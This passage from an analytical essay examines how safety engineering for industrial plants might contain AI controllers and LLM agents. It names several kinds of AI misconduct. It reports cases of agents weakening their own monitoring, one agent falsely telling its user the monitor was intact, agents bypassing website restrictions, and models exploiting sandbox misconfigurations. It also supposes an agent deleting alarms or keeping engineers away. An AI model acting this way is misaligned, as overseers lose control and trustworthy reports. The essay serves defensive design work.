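Many engineers object that these standards assume developers can specify and test a system's behaviour in advance. Under IEC 61508, a team specifies what the safety software must do, builds it and checks it against the specification. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from its training data, and no specification lists what it should do in every state. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at integrity levels 2 to 4. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure and that its decisions are hard to audit.

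Testing alone cannot easily fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than one time in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, or about 30,000 for one in 10,000. A simulator can run that many, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator's model of rare faults, and engineers have to start the count again each time they retrain the system.

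The reply is that nobody has to certify the controller if a fixed protective layer encloses it. The reactor's safety system needs a correct pressure reading, a correct limit and a working valve, and engineers can specify and test all three. The controller then doesn't have to be predictable while the pressure is below 8 bar. CISA and its partners similarly advise owners to establish safe operating bounds for equipment.

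This works well for the reactor, but the safety layer still depends on some assumptions about the controller. Suppose pressure has never risen faster than 0.1 bar per second. After the trip at 8 bar, the reactor would take at least 20 seconds to reach 10 bar, and the valve needs five seconds to close. A learning controller then starts opening three feeds at once to speed up production, and pressure rises at 0.5 bar per second. The reactor reaches 10 bar in four seconds, before the valve has closed, even though every part of the safety system worked as specified.

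Engineers can prevent this by designing for the worst conditions the equipment allows instead of the worst the old controller produced. They could fit narrower feed pipes, or lower the trip limit to 7 bar, which would give the valve six seconds. Either change would reduce production somewhat. The more freedom the controller has, the more of these combinations engineers must consider. They won't install a sensor or valve for a hazard they haven't identified, and slow wear may never cross a trip limit.

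A protection system also needs a safe state to move the plant to. Closing a feed valve will make many reactors safe. In a data centre, cutting power to overheating servers saves the hardware but interrupts services. On a grid, protecting one machine can endanger the rest, as happened in Spain.

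## General-purpose AI agents in control of equipment

A fixed protective layer works best when engineers can foresee what the controller might do. It is harder to foresee the actions of a general-purpose agent, an AI system that uses a large language model to plan and operate software tools across many tasks. Luo and colleagues' controller read 50 sensor values and sent 12 commands, while a general-purpose agent in the same building could also read the maintenance manuals, rewrite the control program and email the chiller's manufacturer.

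### Language models in buildings

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to March 2026. It rated none as ready for industry to adopt now, three as near-term and 63 as research only. Of the 15 studies that dealt mainly with control, 12 tested their method only in simulation. The most common models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both are now far behind the best models, so the results probably understate what current agents could do.

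Most of the evidence on control in real buildings comes from one programme, Office-in-the-Loop. A language model received overhead heat maps of an office, sensor readings and comments from the people working there, and chose setpoints for the heating and cooling. Over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, the version that relied on the language model alone cut energy use by 47.9%. People stayed in the loop, so the trial did not test autonomous control.

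That saving is more than three times the 13% average that Khabbazi and colleagues found for field tests in commercial buildings. If the office was part of a larger building, heat from neighbouring rooms may explain some of it. The trial was also too short to include many equipment faults.

In a second project's tests, a language model controlling a large hospital's chillers saved 1.9% more energy than an expert policy. Neubauer and colleagues found that these tests took place in a simulation calibrated to the plant, although the developers call the project a field study. The tests therefore could not show how the model would respond to a network delay, a broken sensor or an operator who intervened.

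The control prototypes in the review had no formal layer of constraints between the model's output and the equipment. Written instructions to the model cannot replace one, because they do not enforce comfort limits or equipment capacities. Neubauer and colleagues suggest software that enforces the limits, watchdogs with their own sensors, and a hard-coded fallback controller. Google's cooling system had close equivalents of most of these by 2018.

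Language models can also give different answers to the same question. One optimization system in the review produced different recommendations from run to run, so one good test is weak evidence of how the next run will go. If an agent proposes a dangerous setpoint one time in 50, it has about an 82% chance of passing ten independent tests.

### A growing season of irreversible decisions

*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) compares language-model agents with reinforcement learning on a simulated wheat field. The season lasted 241 days, and the controller could irrigate or apply nitrogen, phosphorus or potassium. It could not remove fertilizer from the soil, and it received the size of the harvest only at the end of the season.

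The agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with no training for the task. Each decision went through the same steps:

1. Six fixed programs summarized the readings, which covered weather, soil and nutrients.
2. A manager agent combined the summaries, without adding measurements or choosing an action.
3. A decision agent picked one of 17 actions.
4. A revision agent checked the amount and could raise or lower it.
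5. A fixed program confirmed that the action was valid and within set limits.
6. A reflection agent judged the outcome and sent advice to the other three agents.

The agents managed the crop about as well as the reinforcement learner in the weather and soil on which the learner had trained. They did substantially better than the learner in a different year, place and soil, and used only a fraction of the fertilizer and water. A language model has general knowledge of wheat that it can apply to any field, whereas the learner had trained on only one. A learner trained in many climates would have been a stronger comparison, and two simulated settings are too few to show how often the agents would fail.

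The safeguards also had a gap, because the revision agent could not cancel an action or replace it with doing nothing. A reviewer of equipment commands needs the power to refuse them. If the decision agent wrongly inferred a shortage of nitrogen, the revision agent could only reduce the dose. The fixed program would catch an impossible amount, but it did not check whether the crop needed feeding.

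### Driving a humanoid robot

Language models are also getting better at controlling machines. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes.

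OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, but in only 31 of the other 70. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

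Even after ten successes in ten attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Astra's overall score of 71 is higher than its success rate because Artificial Analysis gives credit for partial progress. In a plant, partial progress can be worse than none. For example, an agent that closes the old cooling loop but fails to open the new one leaves the hall without cooling.

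Real robots are harder to control, but progress on them is also fast. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on two-armed robots, running each of 16 tasks 30 times. Its average success rate was 41.2%, up from the 19.6% its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated robot controller, but adds that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

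An agent does not need to be good at low-level control to run a plant. In tests before November, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. A supervisory controller in a chiller plant has the second, easier job, because PID loops move the valves.

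### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

The agents in these experiments had little opportunity to interfere with the people watching them. Agents that do office and programming work have more, and in October 2026 two AI companies published cases in which agents had gone past their limits, though neither disclosure involved running a plant.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents at OpenAI in which an agent considered whether to preserve a monitoring safeguard, then took a routine coding instruction as permission to weaken it. One of the agents later told its user, falsely, that it had left the monitor in place. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the incidents happened during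 internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that its model Claude took on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that most were cases of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which the agent could not finish its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

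These cases show that such behaviour happens, but its frequency can't be estimated without knowing the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The companies also rated the severity themselves. Their admission that the incidents occurred is more credible than their view that little harm resulted, although nothing in the published accounts contradicts that view.

The tasks were ordinary, which is the worrying part for a plant. Suppose a manager asks an agent to deal with a nuisance alarm on a chiller. The agent could correct the sensor's wiring diagram, file a request for a technician, or delete the alarm. Deleting the alarm is the fastest way to complete the task, and the agent could choose it without any wish to escape supervision.

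### Commands and limits

Luo and colleagues could check up to 100,000 candidate commands at each step because each was a set of twelve values. An agent with tools has no such short, fixed list of values to set. If it can write and run programs, engineers cannot check its options one by one, and no general procedure can predict everything an arbitrary program will do.

Engineers can restore the list of actions by letting the agent reach the equipment only through an interface that accepts named setpoints within fixed ranges. The agent can still write programs for its own analysis on a computer not connected to the plant. Kaushik and colleagues' menu of 17 actions shows that an agent can be useful with a short list.

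The agent's inputs need limits too. A language model can pick up new instructions from the manuals, work orders and messages it reads, whereas a faulty sensor can only give a narrow controller a wrong number. Neubauer and colleagues found that few designs check where such text came from or guard against instructions planted by an attacker. An interface that keeps each setpoint within a fixed range limits the damage whatever the agent has read, although an attacker could still push every setpoint to the edge of its range.

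Limits set in advance are much less effective when they exist only in the agent's instructions, which the agent has to interpret, than when separate software enforces them. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks that stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries more clearly might have prevented some of its failures. It adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day, so it also relies on training and automatic checks.

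The facility managers in the Trane trials had trouble listing every unacceptable situation for a controller with twelve commands. For an agent with tools, a list of forbidden actions would never be complete. A list of permitted actions is much shorter, and the software can block everything else. The agent will sometimes have to ask staff to approve a harmless action, which takes up their time.

### Planning horizon and speed

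An agent told to cut this month's electricity bill has a far longer horizon than Luo and colleagues' controller, which looks 15 minutes ahead. The agent could work out that engineers are likely to take over during the next heatwave and that changing the maintenance calendar would keep them away.

OpenAI found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs. Training them to retain instructions produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. A plant agent that runs for weeks could similarly lose a warning given on its first day, such as "never run both pumps from the same power supply".

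Staff could shorten the agent's time horizon by restarting it every shift with fresh instructions, but this helps only if they also control what carries over. In the humanoid test, the models kept only notes and code from practice, so an agent's notes can carry a plan from one session to the next. A person or a separate program would have to review the notes at each restart.

The assumption that decisions are slow seems to hold best. The hospital chiller system needed about two seconds per control step, which is fast enough for choosing how many chillers to run but far too slow for the fastest control loops. Even at that speed, an agent could act faster than a person could check its work. In the five minutes between two ordinary supervisory decisions, it could take 150 steps, and a person who spent 20 seconds checking each one would need 50 minutes.

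An agent that can install programs is not limited by its own speed, because a program can move a valve many times a second while the agent works on something else. An easy fix is for the interface to reject programs and accept only one set of commands every five minutes.

### The monitor, the switch and the fallback

In the Trane trials, none of the controller's twelve commands could affect the switch that staff used to disable it. That separation cannot be assumed for an agent that maintains control software, because its job may include editing alarms and permissions. "The Off-Switch Game" analyzes when a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone, but OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring during routine coding work, and OpenAI cannot yet fully explain why.

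Owners can restore the separation by running the monitor and the switch on other machines, with passwords the agent never has. The agent should also have no access to the independent protection that safety standards already require. If the agent proposes changes to alarms, a person should make those changes.

Staff should also check the monitor directly instead of asking the agent about it, because one of OpenAI's agents gave a false answer. For example, a small program could send a test alarm every minute and switch the plant to the fallback controller if the alarm does not arrive. If the test ran only hourly, a hall that overheats in ten minutes could be lost before anyone noticed the monitor was off.

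Isolation depends on careful configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through records of recent evaluations for agents that had escaped their sandbox, a closed-off test environment. In evaluations run inside the company's sandbox tooling, the search found no agent that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. A plant's network has usually grown over decades, so it probably contains more such mistakes than a purpose-built test environment.

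The remaining assumption, that a fallback controller can do the agent's whole job, still holds if the agent only chooses setpoints, because the old rules can choose them too. But an owner might also have the agent diagnose faults, schedule repairs and answer tenants' complaints. If-then rules cannot take over all of that, and after a year the staff who used to do it may have left.

The fallback, however, only has to keep the plant safe while people catch up on the agent's other work, and most repairs and complaints can wait until morning. Owners can keep such a fallback workable by separating cooling from the agent's other duties, so that switching the agent off never removes the only record of which pump is running. They would also need to switch the agent off regularly, as was done every other day in the Trane trials, to find out what has come to depend on it.

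### Whether narrow controllers show how to contain capable ones

One view is that engineers already know how to let general-purpose agents control equipment safely. A safety filter or a reactor's emergency shutdown system works the same way whether the command comes from a neural network, a language model or a human operator. On this view, a more capable agent is another untrusted source of setpoints, and the owner needs the same interface, filter and fallback as before.

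The opposing view is that the narrow controllers were safe largely because they could do so little. The 2,000 hours without a temperature violation in Chinese server rooms show that a controller of fans and valves can stay within a limit, but they are no evidence of how an agent would behave if it could edit the file that stores the limit.

The first view is right about the physical equipment, as long as engineers design the protection for the worst that the equipment allows. The second is right about the software around it, where the October disclosures show agents weakening safeguards during ordinary work. Much therefore depends on whether owners will keep a capable agent behind a narrow interface when it could do more without one.

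The experiments suggest that the interface need not reduce performance much. In the wheat field, the agents kept their advantage in an unfamiliar climate even though they had only 17 actions. In the hospital simulation, the gain over an expert policy was small, so an owner might lose little by not letting a language model control the chillers. Neubauer and colleagues expect language models to be most useful for reading scattered documents and helping operators, neither of which requires permission to send commands.

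An owner could therefore split the work between two agents. One would read everything but write only advice, and the other would read only numbers and send only setpoints. Owners will be tempted to merge the two for maintenance, because an agent that can find a mistake in the control program can usually fix it faster than the engineer who has to approve the fix. Keeping the agents separate means waiting for the engineer, and on most days the wait will seem to have no benefit.

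### Approval for irreversible steps

Few commands in a plant are irreversible, so the plant could require human approval for only those. If 2% of a cooling controller's 288 daily commands needed approval, staff would receive about six requests a day, few enough to think about each one.

Something other than the agent has to decide which steps need approval, since an agent that misjudges a step as harmless would not ask for approval. Commands also have to be checked for their combined effect. Suppose an agent asks on Monday to drain the cold-water tank for cleaning, on Tuesday to send the standby pump for repair, and on Wednesday to stop the second chiller to save energy. Each request is reasonable by itself, but after the third, a single pump failure would leave the hall without cooling. The approval gate should therefore check whether the plant could still return to a safe state, as a predictive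 safety filter does, and show the approver what is already out of service.

AI companies use automatic versions of such gates. Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that detects attempts to probe or escape them, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitor examines an agent's whole run for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user. A monitor that examines the whole run is more likely to catch the combined actions on the tank, the pump and the chiller.

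Both responses need changes before they can be used in a plant. When a monitor pauses a cooling controller, the last command stays in force while the weather and the load keep changing, whereas a paused coding agent's files stay as they are until someone returns. A pause in a plant therefore has to start a handover to the fallback controller.

### Staged authority and rollback

Under staged authority, an agent begins in shadow mode, then gives advice, then controls a small part of the plant, and gains more control only after a good record. The operator of the Chinese server rooms expanded its controller's authority in steps like these. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI similarly restored limited access to a model it had paused, and saw no major safeguard failures over the following weeks. That is mildly encouraging about limited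 access, but it can't show how the model would behave with broader access.

Such a record goes out of date quickly because AI is improving so fast. The Trane trials took three months at each site, while the success rate in XDOF's robot tests more than doubled in two months. An owner who completed a careful trial could find that a much stronger model was already available, and the trial's results would not apply to it. Neubauer and colleagues also warn that providers can update hosted models without telling users, which a contract for a fixed version would prevent. The agent should return to an earlier stage after any change of model, or after any large change in the code and notes it has written for itself.

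Rollback, which restores a saved state after a mistake, suits a plant's software well because staff can keep copies of the setpoints, alarm limits and control programs where the agent cannot alter them, and can restore them in minutes. Rollback cannot remove fertilizer from a field or repair a compressor. It also cannot reverse the effects outside the system of submitting a sensitive form to a real website, which is one of Anthropic's categories.

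Restoring old settings can do harm if the plant has changed since. Yesterday's setpoints may provide too little cooling today, and last month's program may try to start a pump that has since been removed for repair. A rollback should therefore restore the alarms and programs, check them against the equipment in service, and let a fallback controller choose the setpoints from current temperatures. If this process takes ten minutes and the hall overheats in five, something faster has to protect the servers in the meantime.
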